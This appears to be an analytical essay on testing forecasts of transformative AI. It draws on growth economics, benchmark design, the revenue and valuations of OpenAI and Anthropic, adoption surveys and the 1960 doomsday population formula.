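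How much weak links matter depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one thing can make up for less of another. Extra software can make up for a shortage of nurses if the elasticity is high, but if it is zero, the economy needs the two in fixed proportions and software beyond that proportion adds nothing to output. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) assumes an elasticity below 1, so total output stays finite even if some tasks are done in infinite amounts.

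A small example shows the effect. Divide all work into two equally important groups, computer-based tasks with productivity A and all other tasks with productivity B, and set the elasticity at 0.5. Output is then the harmonic mean of the two:

Output = 1 / (½ × 1/A + ½ × 1/B) = 2AB / (A + B)

If A and B both start at 1, output is 1. If AI makes the computer-based tasks ten times as productive, output rises to 20/11, or about 1.82. If it makes them a thousand times as productive, output is still just under 2, and even unlimited productivity in these tasks, which are half of the total, would only double output.

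A doubling is still a large gain if it happens quickly. It adds almost 15% a year if spread over five years, about 7% over ten and 2.3% over thirty. Once the doubling is complete, growth falls back to the pace the other tasks allow.

The same formula shows why sales are a poor measure of a powerful technology. In a competitive market, the computer-based tasks would receive B/(A + B) of all spending. Their share falls from half to 1/11, or 9%, once they are ten times as productive. Total spending on them falls by about two-thirds, even though the economy grows by 82%.

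The result depends heavily on how much of the work AI improves. With the elasticity still at 0.5, unlimited productivity in a share s of all tasks can multiply output by at most 1/(1 − s):

| Share of tasks with unlimited productivity | Output multiplied by at most | Growth per year if this takes ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.02 | 0.2% |
| 30% | 1.43 | 3.6% |
| 50% | 2 | 7.2% |
| 90% | 10 | 26% |
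| 99% | 100 | 58% |
| 100% | No limit | No limit |

The first row roughly describes software, which according to Conversable Economist makes up about 2% of the American economy. Raising the share of tasks automated from 2% to 50% only doubles output, but raising it from 90% to 99% multiplies output by ten.

The elasticity matters just as much. The Stanford economist Charles Jones has calculated that GDP could rise by only 19% even if AI replaced all cognitive labour, which is half of the economy's inputs. In the example above, lowering the elasticity from 0.5 to 0.2 gives the same 19%, while raising it to 0.8 would allow output to grow sixteenfold. Jones and Tonetti cite an estimate of 0.4 to 0.5, but it is for capital and labour as a whole. Nobody has measured how well an economy full of highly capable AI could work around its remaining bottlenecks.

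The example also assumes that people whose work AI takes over do nothing else. Suppose instead that half of all workers do computer-based tasks, and that they all move to the other tasks and do them as well as the people already there. The number of people doing the other tasks doubles, so output quadruples, or grows by almost 15% a year over ten years. The real effect would probably be smaller because accountants can't immediately become nurses or electricians, but weak links alone do not rule out very fast growth for a decade.

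### The dispute over double-digit growth

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) think that economic growth above 10% a year is extremely unlikely in the next ten to fifteen years, and that 4 to 5% is a more reasonable baseline. They examine higher predictions from Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic and has said that AI could push growth to around 10 to 15%, and the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner, who has suggested 30% and beyond. Moll and Imas reach this view even though they describe themselves as "extremely bullish on AI" and think that an explosion in capabilities is already happening.

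They recommend asking how much richer people will be in fifteen years before working out the growth rate. An economy that doubles in fifteen years grows by 4.7% a year. One that grows by 16.6% a year becomes ten times as large in fifteen years and a hundred times as large in thirty. People who can easily imagine 15% growth may find a hundredfold increase within thirty years harder to imagine.

Moll and Imas accept that double-digit growth is possible in theory, and that a standard textbook model can produce it. If machines replace workers, an economy can build more "workers" out of its own output, and a shortage of people no longer holds it back. But they argue that five assumptions all have to hold:

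- AI automates work quickly throughout the economy, and not only in fields such as software.
- People keep spending heavily on what AI automates, instead of on what it does not. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Imas gave the example of goods and services that people value partly because a human being was involved.
- Someone buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it. Rungcharoenkitkul (2026), in *Transformative AI and demand bottlenecks*, describes how this could fail. Automation on a large scale raises the share of output that goes into investment, which could leave too small a consumer market to reward further innovation in AI.
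- AI-driven cyber incidents don't destroy a lot of economic value.
- AI automates research, so that technology itself improves explosively.

If each of the five conditions had a 60% chance of being met and they were independent, the chance of meeting all five would be only 8%. But they are not independent, because an AI that could do most research could probably do most other office work too, so the combined chance would be higher.

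It is also doubtful that a short burst of double-digit growth needs all five. *Full Automation is Unlikely and Unnecessary for Explosive Growth* accepts that the task with the slowest productivity growth sets the pace in the long run, but argues that automating only some tasks can still cause a temporary surge. In the model described in Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, growth may exceed 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks, though growth above 30% requires automating 50 to 70%. In the table above, automating 30% of tasks can raise output by no more than 43%. Two years of 20% growth come to 44%, so a surge of that size could roughly fit within that limit if it ended quickly. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how fast automation comes and how long the surge lasts.

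The best reply to the weak-link argument is that full automation would leave no weak links. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) considers AI that can substitute very effectively for people in producing goods and doing research. More ideas would then lead to more output, more output would pay for more AI systems, and these would produce more ideas. Each round would add to the number of researchers, which today grows only as fast as people can train new ones. Davidson concludes that growth above 30% a year by 2100 is "plausible but far from certain".

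Davidson's employer had recruited the Northwestern economist Benjamin Jones to review the work, and he found the figure implausible. Understanding AI's *The case for—and against—rapid AI-driven growth* quotes his objection that the better technologies get, "the more we are left struggling with what those technologies don't do". Light, for instance, was once expensive but is now so cheap that making it cheaper would hardly affect the economy.

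The two camps are closer on the mathematics than they appear. AEI's *Transformative growth with AI is likely, explosive growth is science fiction* points out that Charles Jones, the Stanford economist who calculated the 19%, agrees that replacing all labour in both production and research would create feedback that accelerates growth. But Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that growth will accelerate only after AI has removed the vast majority of weak links, which delays the large gains. Davidson was writing about the whole century, while Moll and Imas explicitly decline to argue about 2080 or 2100, so all of them could be right.

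Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, their overall efficiency would have grown 87% less by 2023. In their simulations of the future, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075 if AI continues the historical pattern. If the whole economy starts to automate as fast as the computer industry has, incomes in the model become infinite around 2060, when the last weak links disappear.

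These dates deserve little confidence. Jones and Tonetti call their paper preliminary and warn that the numbers may change. They asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks firms had automated in each year, a measurement they call "heroic". *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) objects that the model spreads innovation across all tasks, whereas real companies would aim it at the bottlenecks because they would profit most there. It also suggests adding "digital workers", whose numbers could grow as fast as firms invested in them. Both changes would speed up growth, but its author admits that suggesting improvements is far easier than building a model that includes them.

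Moll has also bet on the question, which required him to choose a precise economic milestone. Under the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill and two others win if American real GDP per head rises at least 15% above its previous peak within a year, by the end of 2033. They staked $60,000 against $240,000 from Moll and a partner, so their side of the bet is worth taking for anyone who thinks the chance is above 20%.

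The terms specify the official data series, how to handle close cases, and that the population must count only human beings. Under the rule about the previous peak, a recovery from a recession doesn't count. If GDP per head fell by 10% and then rose by 16%, it would be only about 4% above its old peak. The main gap is that the terms don't say who will arbitrate a dispute. The bet also doesn't settle the wider argument, because Moll would still win it after five years of 12% growth, even though such growth would refute Moll and Imas.

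### What a test score can hide

Capability milestones avoid most of these difficulties because a laboratory can test a model on the day it is released. But these tests, called benchmarks, have their own problems.

Some capability tests have mistakes in their marking keys. If the key is wrong on 8 of 100 questions, a system that answers every question correctly scores 92%. A forecast that some system will reach 95% then fails, even if a perfect system exists. It could come true only if a system learned to repeat some of the key's mistakes.

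Leaked questions, by contrast, inflate scores. AI systems learn from huge collections of text, which sometimes include the test. Suppose a system has seen 40 of the 100 questions with their answers and can solve half of the rest. It scores 70%, although its real ability is 50%. Sarma and colleagues note that researchers have documented such contamination in many widely used tests, and that leading tests often become too easy within two years. A forecast for 2035 that relies on a test from 2026 will probably be far too easy to meet, or impossible to interpret. Sarma and colleagues favour tests that add new questions every month, and question sets that an independent body keeps secret.

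How people run a test also affects the result. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard software and 99.9% with the adapter. The standard software is better for comparing models because it treats them all alike. The adapter gives a better idea of what this model can do with suitable support, which is closer to how a customer would use it. Doubters and believers who each quote only the score that supports their view could argue without disagreeing about any fact.

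Most benchmarks test an unusual selection of abilities. Wan and colleagues cite an estimate that 39.7% of benchmarking effort goes into subjects such as mathematics and coding, while the related occupations account for 3.5% of American jobs. A model could therefore improve greatly on the usual tests without getting much better at the work most people do.

### Tests built from paid work

Researchers have tried to fix this last problem by building tests from paid work. OpenAI's GDPval, from 2025, covers 44 occupations with 30 assignments each. OpenAI chose the mainly office-based occupations with the largest total pay in each of the nine sectors that individually contribute more than 5% of American GDP. People who do the work supplied the assignments, which ask for finished products such as a legal brief, not just the research behind one. Wan and colleagues praise this quality, but estimate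 that the assignments cost more than $500,000 to produce and cover less than 5% of American occupations.

The Remote Labor Index, also from 2025, gives AI whole projects that freelancers did for clients and tests whether a reasonable client would accept the result. This is harder than doing well on separate assignments, because a project with one unusable part may be worthless to the client. It is also closer to the point at which a client pays. But the index covers only work that a freelancer can do remotely and deliver as a file, so it too leaves out nursing, construction and most of management.

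Wan and colleagues aimed for much wider coverage at a much lower price. They started from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of work, which divides 1,016 occupations into 18,796 tasks. They took some test questions from about 4.5 million real chatbot conversations and had a language model write the rest. This cost less than $1,000. OpenAI's freely available gpt-oss-120b did best of the ten models they compared. Their rankings of models within an occupation agreed fairly well with GDPval's, with an average correlation of 0.67 (1 is perfect agreement).

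The drawback of the low price is that another language model marked the answers, by comparing each with an older model's answer. A high score therefore shows that a model's answers were judged better than the older model's, but not that they are as good as a professional's. The ten models were also far from the strongest available in late 2026, so the ranking is weak evidence about the current state of the technology.

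Wan and colleagues also had a language model play a worker, break each task into steps, and estimate how much faster a chatbot would make each step. By this estimate, in 46.6% of occupations AI could save at least a quarter of the time on at least half of the tasks. An older method, which compares tasks with a general list of what AI can do, gave 68.7%.

A restaurant host's job shows why the two methods differ. The older method estimated that AI could save 80 to 100% of the time spent taking reservations. The simulation, which went through the task step by step, estimated 0 to 25%, because a chatbot can't do much without a connection to the restaurant's waiting list or telephone. With that connection, it would help a lot. The obstacle is therefore in deployment, and a more capable chatbot would not remove it.

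Anthropic's Claude had little or no recorded use on 79.4% of the tasks where AI could save at least a quarter of the time. This is some of the best evidence of a gap between capability and use, but it probably overstates the gap. People may do these tasks with ChatGPT or another product, and the time savings were estimated by a language model, with nobody timing workers to check them. Wan and colleagues stress that saving time on tasks does not guarantee higher productivity or job losses.

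A forecaster can set both a capability milestone and an economic one. For example, they could predict that by the end of 2028 an AI will match professionals on a secret test of paid assignments, and that by the end of 2032 firms will use AI for a third of such assignments. The two predictions together are more informative than either alone. If only the first comes true, the forecaster was right about the technology but wrong about how quickly firms would adopt it. Hinton could have learned more from his forecast if he had split it this way.

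| Milestone | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| A score on a benchmark | That a system can answer these questions under these conditions | That it works reliably, or does well at ordinary jobs |
| Completing long tasks with a stated success rate | How far people can rely on the system without checking | That employers are allowed or willing to use it |
| Matching professionals on paid assignments | That it could do some work people now pay for | That it can do a whole job, or that firms will reorganise around it |
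| A stated share of workers or tasks using AI | That the system has got past the obstacles to deployment | How much anyone gains from it |
| A stated level of sales | That customers think it is worth the price | Benefits that are free, or progress that makes it cheaper |
| A stated rate of productivity or GDP growth | That the whole economy produces more | That AI is the cause, or, if growth stays low, that AI is weak |

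## Weighing revenue, investment and company valuations

OpenAI and Anthropic announce or leak new revenue figures every few weeks, long before anyone can measure AI's effect on productivity. These figures can test a forecast only against a rival view that predicts something different. One view is that AI is transformative and will do most of the mental work people now do within about fifteen years. The rival view is that AI is an ordinary success like the smartphone, earning its makers a fortune and changing many jobs while people still do most of the work.

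| Indicator | Who reports it | If AI is transformative | If AI is an ordinary success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue: what customers pay | Developers or anonymous sources, often without an audit | Grows fast, perhaps into the trillions | Grows fast, then levels off |
| Investment: what companies spend in the hope of later sales | Company filings and the press | High | High while optimism lasts |
| Valuation: the price of expected profits | Stock markets, or investors in private funding rounds | High, unless rivals or governments take the profits | High while optimism lasts |
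| Adoption: how many firms use AI | Statistical agencies and consultancies | Most firms use it for most of their work | Most firms use it for some of their work |
| Users' profits: what those firms earn from it | The firms themselves, in surveys | Small at first, then uncertain | Small at first, then moderate |

The two views predict much the same results on every indicator for the first few years. They differ mainly in how high revenue eventually rises and how much of each firm's work AI takes over.

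### Revenue forecasts and results

Anthropic's run-rate revenue rose from about $71 billion at the end of September 2026 to $81 billion a month later, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B*. OpenAI's was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier, according to people familiar with the matter cited in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). The latest figures for the two companies add up to about $131 billion.

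| Forecast | Predicted run rate | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*: the largest developer in September 2026 | $38 billion | $71 billion (Anthropic) |
| Superforecasters: OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | $90 billion | About $131 billion |
| Todd: all leading developers at the end of 2026 | $225 billion | About $131 billion for the two largest sellers above |
| OpenAI: its own revenue at the end of 2026 | $70 billion | About $50 billion in November |

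The best-known forecasts were therefore much too low, but not all forecasts were. Todd thinks revenue may be the one area where he was too optimistic, although the result could still fall within his range. OpenAI's projection comes from The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026), which reports what a source told Reuters about the company's talks with investors.

All the figures in the table are run rates, not audited revenue. The usual method, multiplying the latest month's revenue by 12 (Willison, 2026), can mislead even when sales are steady. A company that sells $100 million a day would report a run rate of $33.6 billion in February and $37.2 billion in March, only because March has three more days. Anthropic avoids part of this problem. It scales up the last 28 days of usage-based revenue but uses a single month for subscriptions, according to The Business Times'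 *Anthropic targets US$1.4 trillion valuation in blockbuster IPO*.

A company's run rate can also be far from its revenue for the year. Anthropic's run rate was about $9 billion at the end of 2025, but Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026) gives its revenue for that year as $4.59 billion. Both figures can be right, because sales were much higher in December than in January. The run rate was a poor predictor of the following year's revenue too. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026), citing the company's stock-market filing, reports revenue of $33.24 billion for the first nine months of 2026.

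Short-term growth rates are even less reliable. Anthropic's run rate rose from $65 billion to $71 billion in August and September, a pace that would add 70% in a year. It then rose to $81 billion in October, and at that pace it would grow almost fivefold in a year. Depending on the period chosen, these figures could support a claim that the boom was fading or that it was speeding up.

The two companies also count sales through cloud partners differently. Anthropic includes these sales in its revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some of them, according to *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026). If a customer pays a cloud company $100 to use a model and the cloud company keeps $30, the developer could report $100 of revenue and a $30 cost, or only the $70 it receives.

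A difference in accounting seems to have caused a $20 billion gap between two reported figures for OpenAI's annual recurring revenue. In late September, Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, cited unnamed sources who said it was nearing $70 billion. The figure that emerged later was $50 billion, and Freedom Bunker's *From Bad To Worse* (2026) attributes the gap to revenue that belonged to OpenAI's partners. The site is openly hostile to the AI boom, but its explanation fits the known difference in accounting. A forecast that OpenAI would pass $60 billion by the end of September would have been correct only under the higher figure.

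Booked revenue is a partial check on Todd's claim that the two companies had passed $100 billion by July. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic booked about $17 billion and OpenAI about $10 billion, though The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) attributes OpenAI's figure to an anonymous source. Four such quarters would bring in $108 billion, so the claim doesn't depend on one unusually good month, but it still adds together two kinds of revenue.

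A forecast about AI should use the industry's total revenue, because a single company's sales also depend on its rivals. By one measure that Freedom Bunker takes from the Wall Street Journal, OpenAI's share of business spending on OpenAI and Anthropic rose from about 20% in January to nearly 60% after it released GPT-6 in September, then fell back to the mid-30s. OpenAI's weak autumn is bad news for its investors but poor evidence about AI as a whole, because many businesses were paying Anthropic instead.

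Even total revenue understates progress when prices fall. Lower prices on new models and discounts for some customers reduced Anthropic's third-quarter revenue growth by about $600 million, The Business Times reports. Without them, revenue would have risen by about 52% instead of 47%, assuming customers had bought just as much.

### Choosing a threshold that separates the rivals

Imagine a forecaster at the start of 2025 who gives the transformative view a 20% chance and the ordinary view 80%. She wants to use the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic in 2030 as a test, so she has to choose a threshold. The probabilities in this example are invented:

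| Threshold for 2030 | Chance of passing if transformative | Chance of passing if ordinary | Belief in the transformative view after a pass | Belief after a miss | Average change in belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 95% | 80% | 23% | 6% | 5 points |
| $500 billion | 75% | 30% | 38% | 8% | 14 points |
| $1 trillion | 60% | 5% | 75% | 10% | 18 points |
| $2 trillion | 30% | 1% | 88% | 15% | 9 points |
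| $10 trillion | 2% | 0.01% | 98% | 20% | Under 1 point |

Passing $100 billion would raise her belief in the transformative view only from 20% to 23%, because it is likely under both views, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.2. Passing $2 trillion has a likelihood ratio of 30 and would raise her belief from 20% to 88%.

The highest threshold isn't necessarily the best. The companies would probably miss $2 trillion even if AI were transformative, because the transformation might come after 2030 or make AI services very cheap. A miss would lower her belief only from 20% to 15%. She would give a pass just a 7% chance, so she would usually learn little from the test, and she would learn almost nothing from one set at $10 trillion.

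The last column of the table takes both results into account. If *p* is her starting belief, the average change is

2 × *p* × (1 − *p*) × (chance if transformative − chance if ordinary).

With *p* at 20%, this is 0.32 times the gap between the two chances. She should therefore choose the threshold with the widest gap, which here is $1 trillion, where the chances are 60% and 5%.

Comparisons with existing businesses help to judge how much revenue an ordinary success could bring in. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) puts the world's GDP in 2025 at $118 trillion, so combined revenue of $2 trillion for two AI companies would equal about 1.7% of it. Revenue and GDP aren't strictly comparable, because GDP leaves out what firms buy from each other to make their products. Amazon and Walmart, the two largest companies by sales, each took in roughly $700 billion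 in 2025, so the two AI companies would have to sell considerably more than both of them combined.

Some people think an ordinary business could come close to $1 trillion in annual revenue. Goldman Sachs projects that Anthropic alone could have more than $600 billion in annual revenue by 2030, according to a Financial Times report relayed in Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Launches $100 Billion IPO Worth $1.4 Trillion… Or $1.0 Trillion* (2026). Goldman was the lead bank selling Anthropic's shares, which gave it a reason to be optimistic. Earlier in 2026 it led SpaceX's listing and expected revenue from that company's AI division to grow a hundredfold by 2030. But someone who thinks excellent office software could earn $600 billion a year should put the chance of revenue passing $1 trillion under the ordinary view much higher than 5%. Passing $1 trillion would then be weaker evidence for the transformative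 view, so both sides should write down their probabilities before the result is known.

Revenue should change a forecast more if the forecaster had taken a more dismissive view seriously. Suppose the forecaster had given a 40% chance to AI being a fad that customers would soon drop, 40% to an ordinary success and 20% to transformation. If a fad has only a 5% chance of reaching $100 billion in revenue, reaching it cuts the probability of a fad to 4% and raises that of ordinary success to 60% and transformation to 36%. The probability of transformation nearly doubles, although the revenue does almost nothing to distinguish it from ordinary success.

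Spending by existing customers is also more direct evidence against the fad. Anthropic reported "net revenue retention" of about 900%, according to Financial Express, which means that existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as a year earlier. The figure can't show whether they will keep increasing their spending, and Anthropic's five largest customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

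### What investors know and what they hope

Anthropic has committed to spend about $901 billion, mostly on computing power. About half is due by the end of 2030, including $70.7 billion in the year after September 2026, which is almost exactly its run rate at the start of that year. OpenAI has committed to spend around $750 billion by the end of the decade. Neither company could meet these commitments without far higher revenue or much more money from investors.

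The commitments are good evidence of what the companies expect, but weaker evidence that those expectations are right, because managers who were mistaken about AI would have signed the same contracts. Managers do know some things that outsiders don't, including how well unreleased models perform and how much customers plan to buy. Their spending therefore deserves some weight, but less than the results it is meant to produce.

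A valuation is harder to interpret because it combines the chance of success with how much the company would be worth if it succeeded. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026 at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever*. Investors might have paid this because they were confident that Anthropic would be worth about as much as other large technology companies. They might also have paid it for a 10% chance of $15 trillion and a 90% chance of nothing. Both views justify the same price, but only investors with the second view would be betting on anything like AGI, and they would think it unlikely to happen.

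Someone certain that AGI is coming could still refuse to pay $1.5 trillion, because competition might push the price of machine labour down to the cost of electricity and chips, or governments might take most of the profits. Anthropic already competes with cheaper models that customers can download and adapt, some of them from China. A low valuation would then reflect doubts about who will profit from AI rather than about what it will be able to do.

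Share prices also move for reasons unrelated to AI's abilities. The Paypers reports that investors valued Anthropic at up to $2 trillion in early October, $1.4 to $1.5 trillion after the company briefed them on its finances, and $1.2 to $1.3 trillion after the Nasdaq 100 index fell by 6.4% in a day. The Business Times links that week's fall in AI shares to politicians promising tougher regulation of data centres. On 19 November the shares opened at a price that again valued the company at about $2 trillion, later dropped below the offer price, and by early December were 45% above it. If the valuation tracked the probability of AGI, that probability would have fallen by more than a third and recovered within two months. Anthropic's run rate grew by $10 billion in one of those months.

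Market prices are some evidence, because investors lose money when they are wrong and a price combines many people's opinions. But Anthropic's offering raised $81.3 billion, or about 5% of the company's value, so buyers of a small part of the shares set the price for all of them. The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) quotes the analyst Lukas Muehlbauer, who thought some buyers simply didn't want to miss a rare chance to own part of a leading AI company.

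A company's valuation depends on which shares are counted. At $78 a share, Anthropic was worth about $1 trillion based on its existing shares and $1.4 trillion once employees' options and other promised shares were included. A forecast of "a valuation above $1.2 trillion" would need to specify which shares it counts.

A rise in the value of Alphabet or SpaceX can't be credited to AI without working out what the company's other businesses are worth. Alphabet's share price also reflects its search engine, advertising business and self-driving taxis. SpaceX presented itself to investors partly as an AI company when most of its revenue came from other businesses. This is less of a problem for Anthropic, which sells little except AI.

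A rising valuation can make a successful company look like a failing one. Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, but Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) explains that $72.4 billion of this came mainly from the rise in Anthropic's own valuation. The company had borrowed from investors who could exchange their loans for shares. As the shares became more valuable, so did the loans, and accounting rules record that increase as a loss for the borrower. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, notes that the business took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent over the same six months.

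### Forecasts that help to fulfil themselves

Investment and valuations also partly result from the forecasts that people use them to support. Mowshowitz reads the core of Anthropic's business plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, the process Good described in 1965. According to Mint, the prospectus also cites an estimate that AI will add $22.5 trillion to the world economy by 2031, and suggests this is probably too low. Investors who find the forecast convincing will pay more for the shares, so the high price is not independent evidence for it.

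Moore's law is the best-known case of a forecast that attracted the investment it needed to come true. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chip company Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip had been doubling every year, and he forecast that this would continue for ten more years. In 1975 he changed the rate to a doubling every two years. Chipmakers came to plan their products around that pace, and from the 1990s the industry published roadmaps of what each new generation of equipment would have to do. Even a lens supplier that doubted Moore's law had reason to keep to the schedule if it expected its customers and competitors to do so, because it would lose orders if it fell behind.

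Moore's forecast was therefore accurate partly because so many companies spent money to make it so. But their belief and spending would not have been enough if smaller components had stopped working in 1980. The British and French governments believed in Concorde and paid for its development, but it was still expensive to run.

Investment in AI buys chips that help developers build better models, which bring in revenue and attract more investment. High spending can therefore make early AGI more likely even if investors have no special insight into when it will arrive. Forecasters who have already included the extra chips in their estimates of progress should not raise those estimates again because investors seem confident. Comparing the progress the chips produce with what doubters expected gives better evidence.

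Suppliers' investments can make the cycle look stronger than it is. Suppose a chip company invests $10 billion in an AI developer, which spends the money on the company's chips. The developer can announce $10 billion of investment and the chip company $10 billion of sales, although no outside customer has paid for anything. In a similar arrangement, AMD, Broadcom, Nvidia and four other companies agreed to buy $26 billion of Anthropic's shares alongside its public offering, and most of them make or supply the chips and computing power Anthropic depends on. But $26 billion is less than four months of Anthropic's revenue at October's pace, so these deals can't explain most of its sales.

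A forecast can also prompt actions that make it wrong. Dario Amodei has called for developers to "pace the frontier" because he thinks very powerful AI may be close and dangerous. If governments and companies slow development in response, AGI will arrive later than it otherwise would have. Anyone scoring a forecast of early AGI would then need to know whether the forecaster had allowed for such a response.

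### When investors lose money on a technology that works

In the late 1990s, telephone and internet companies laid enormous amounts of optical fibre, especially in the United States. Many of their backers had heard that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, a rate that would multiply it more than twelvefold in a year. Traffic did grow about that fast for a short time in the mid-1990s, but by the end of the decade it was roughly doubling each year. Engineers had also learned to send many colours of light through a single fibre, so each cable could carry far more. The companies had built far too much capacity, and the price of using it collapsed.

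Global Crossing, which laid undersea cables, was once worth about $47 billion. It filed for bankruptcy in January 2002, and its new owner paid $250 million for a majority stake. Yet the internet kept growing, and cheap fibre later carried streamed films. The investors who lost money on Global Crossing had been right that the internet would be important but wrong about how quickly traffic would grow and who would profit.

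A crash in AI shares would therefore be fairly weak evidence against AGI. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that AI shares have a 50% chance of losing half their value within three years if AI is transformative, and a 65% chance if it is an ordinary success. Someone who gave the transformative view a 20% probability would lower it to 16% after such a crash. The crash would be much stronger evidence against a forecast that a particular company would earn $600 billion a year by 2030.

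The high share prices of 1999 were also poor evidence that traffic was still doubling every 100 days, since investors had paid those prices partly because they believed the claim. Unlike fibre, which can last for decades, AI chips become outdated within years. If investors abandoned AI, they might therefore leave less for later companies to use than investors in fibre did. A crash could then delay AGI even if it was weak evidence about whether AGI was possible.

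### Adoption and profit

The US Census Bureau asks a large sample of American firms every two weeks whether they have recently used AI. Figures cited in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) and *AI and Employment* (Alex Tabarrok, 2026) show that the share rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. It will pass 50% in a little under five years if it keeps rising by half a percentage point a month, or in less than three years if it keeps growing at the same percentage rate.

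The survey is better evidence of adoption than a developer's announcement because the Census Bureau has no AI products to sell. But it counts a law firm that uses AI for every contract the same as a café that used it once to write a menu. Most firms will eventually answer yes under either the transformative or the ordinary view. A survey would have to measure how much of each firm's work AI does to distinguish between the two views.

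*The state of AI in 2026*, published in August by the consultancy McKinsey, reports that 40% of companies with more than $1 billion in revenue were expanding their use of AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own), up from 27% a year earlier. However, the share of firms that reported any effect of AI on their earnings stayed at 37%.

Sceptics can reasonably conclude that companies are buying more AI without getting more out of it. Managers might be following fashion, or reporting time saved on tasks that were never worth much. The result looks worse because even a small effect would have counted, and almost two-thirds of firms reported none. Managers who have just spent a lot on AI also have an incentive to find some benefit.

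But gains can grow while the share of firms reporting them stays flat. If the same 37% of firms each earned 1% more because of AI last year and 5% more this year, the survey's headline figure would not change. Under the J-curve, both sides would also expect weak profits at first.

Competition can keep profits low even after AI has become very useful. Suppose two law firms each charge $1,000 for a contract that costs them $800 to prepare, and AI cuts that cost to $300. If competition lowers the price to $500, each firm still earns $200 per contract, while clients pay half as much. Earnings would then be a poor measure of how widely AI had spread or how much it had helped.

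The developers' own profits are also hard to interpret. OpenAI had an operating loss of $10.9 billion on revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026), though its adjusted margin had improved from −150% to −109%. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. That loss included $2 billion in non-cash charges for matching employees' charitable donations, without which Anthropic would have made a profit of about $1.4 billion.

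Losses alone don't show whether a company will succeed. Amazon, which defenders of loss-making companies often mention, opened its online shop in 1995, didn't make a full-year profit until 2003, and went on to great success. Many other internet companies lost money in the 1990s and then closed. A company might lose money because it is building for future customers, or because its customers won't pay what the product costs.

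The sceptics' case would become much stronger if nearly all large firms were using AI by 2030 and the share reporting any effect on earnings was still 37%. Believers could still answer that competition had forced firms to pass the gains on to customers. In that case, the prices of contracts, software and other office work should have fallen sharply, which anyone could check.

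## Testing singularity forecasts with population, growth and interest-rate data

A singularity would affect far more than the sales and profits of AI companies. Economic growth would have to exceed all past rates, and lenders who expected this should demand higher interest. Researchers have looked for early signs in growth and interest-rate data. They have also looked at the world's population, for which one forecast gave an exact date that has now passed.

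### A formula for infinite population

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, collected 24 estimates of the world's population between the time of Christ and 1958 and fitted a formula to them. If *t* is the year, the population is

1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − *t*)^0.99

The divisor shrinks to zero as *t* approaches 2026.87, so the formula gives an infinite population late in 2026. The paper's full title gives the day as Friday, 13 November, though its margin of error was 5.5 years either way. Yakovenko (2025) writes in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* that the day was chosen as a joke because it was von Foerster's birthday.

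Under ordinary compound growth, every doubling takes equally long and the population is always finite. Von Foerster and colleagues thought humans were different because they communicate. A larger population can cooperate more effectively against hunger and other hazards, they reasoned, so it can grow at a higher rate. If the growth rate rises in proportion to the population *N*, then

change in *N* per year = *N*² / *C*, which gives *N* = *C* / (*T* − *t*),

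where *C* is a constant and *T* is the date at which *N* becomes infinite. Their fitted formula is almost exactly this, since its exponent is very close to 1.

With this kind of growth, the population doubles each time half of the remaining years have passed. About 67 years remained in 1960, so the next doubling would take about 33 years, the one after that 17, then 8, and so on, with infinitely many doublings fitting into the 67 years. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) derives the same type of curve as an approximation that holds only while the feedback is weak. The approximation becomes less accurate as the population gets large, so the formula is least reliable near the date it predicts.

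In 1960 the formula gave a population of 2.8 billion, when the true figure was 3.0 billion. It then stayed within about 13% of the truth until 2000:

| Year | Population by the formula | Actual population | Growth rate by the formula | Actual growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 3.3 billion | 3.7 billion | 1.7% | About 2% |
| 1987 | 4.7 billion | 5.0 billion | 2.5% | About 1.8% |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.1 billion | 3.7% | About 1.3% |
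| 2020 | 27 billion | 7.8 billion | 14% | About 1% |

The population growth rate signalled a problem with the formula decades before the total population did. The formula required growth to keep speeding up, but the growth rate had peaked in 1970, according to Johansen and Sornette in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*. Umpleby's 1987 article in Science, listed in his *Papers on World Population*, was still correctly titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", because there were more people than the formula predicted.

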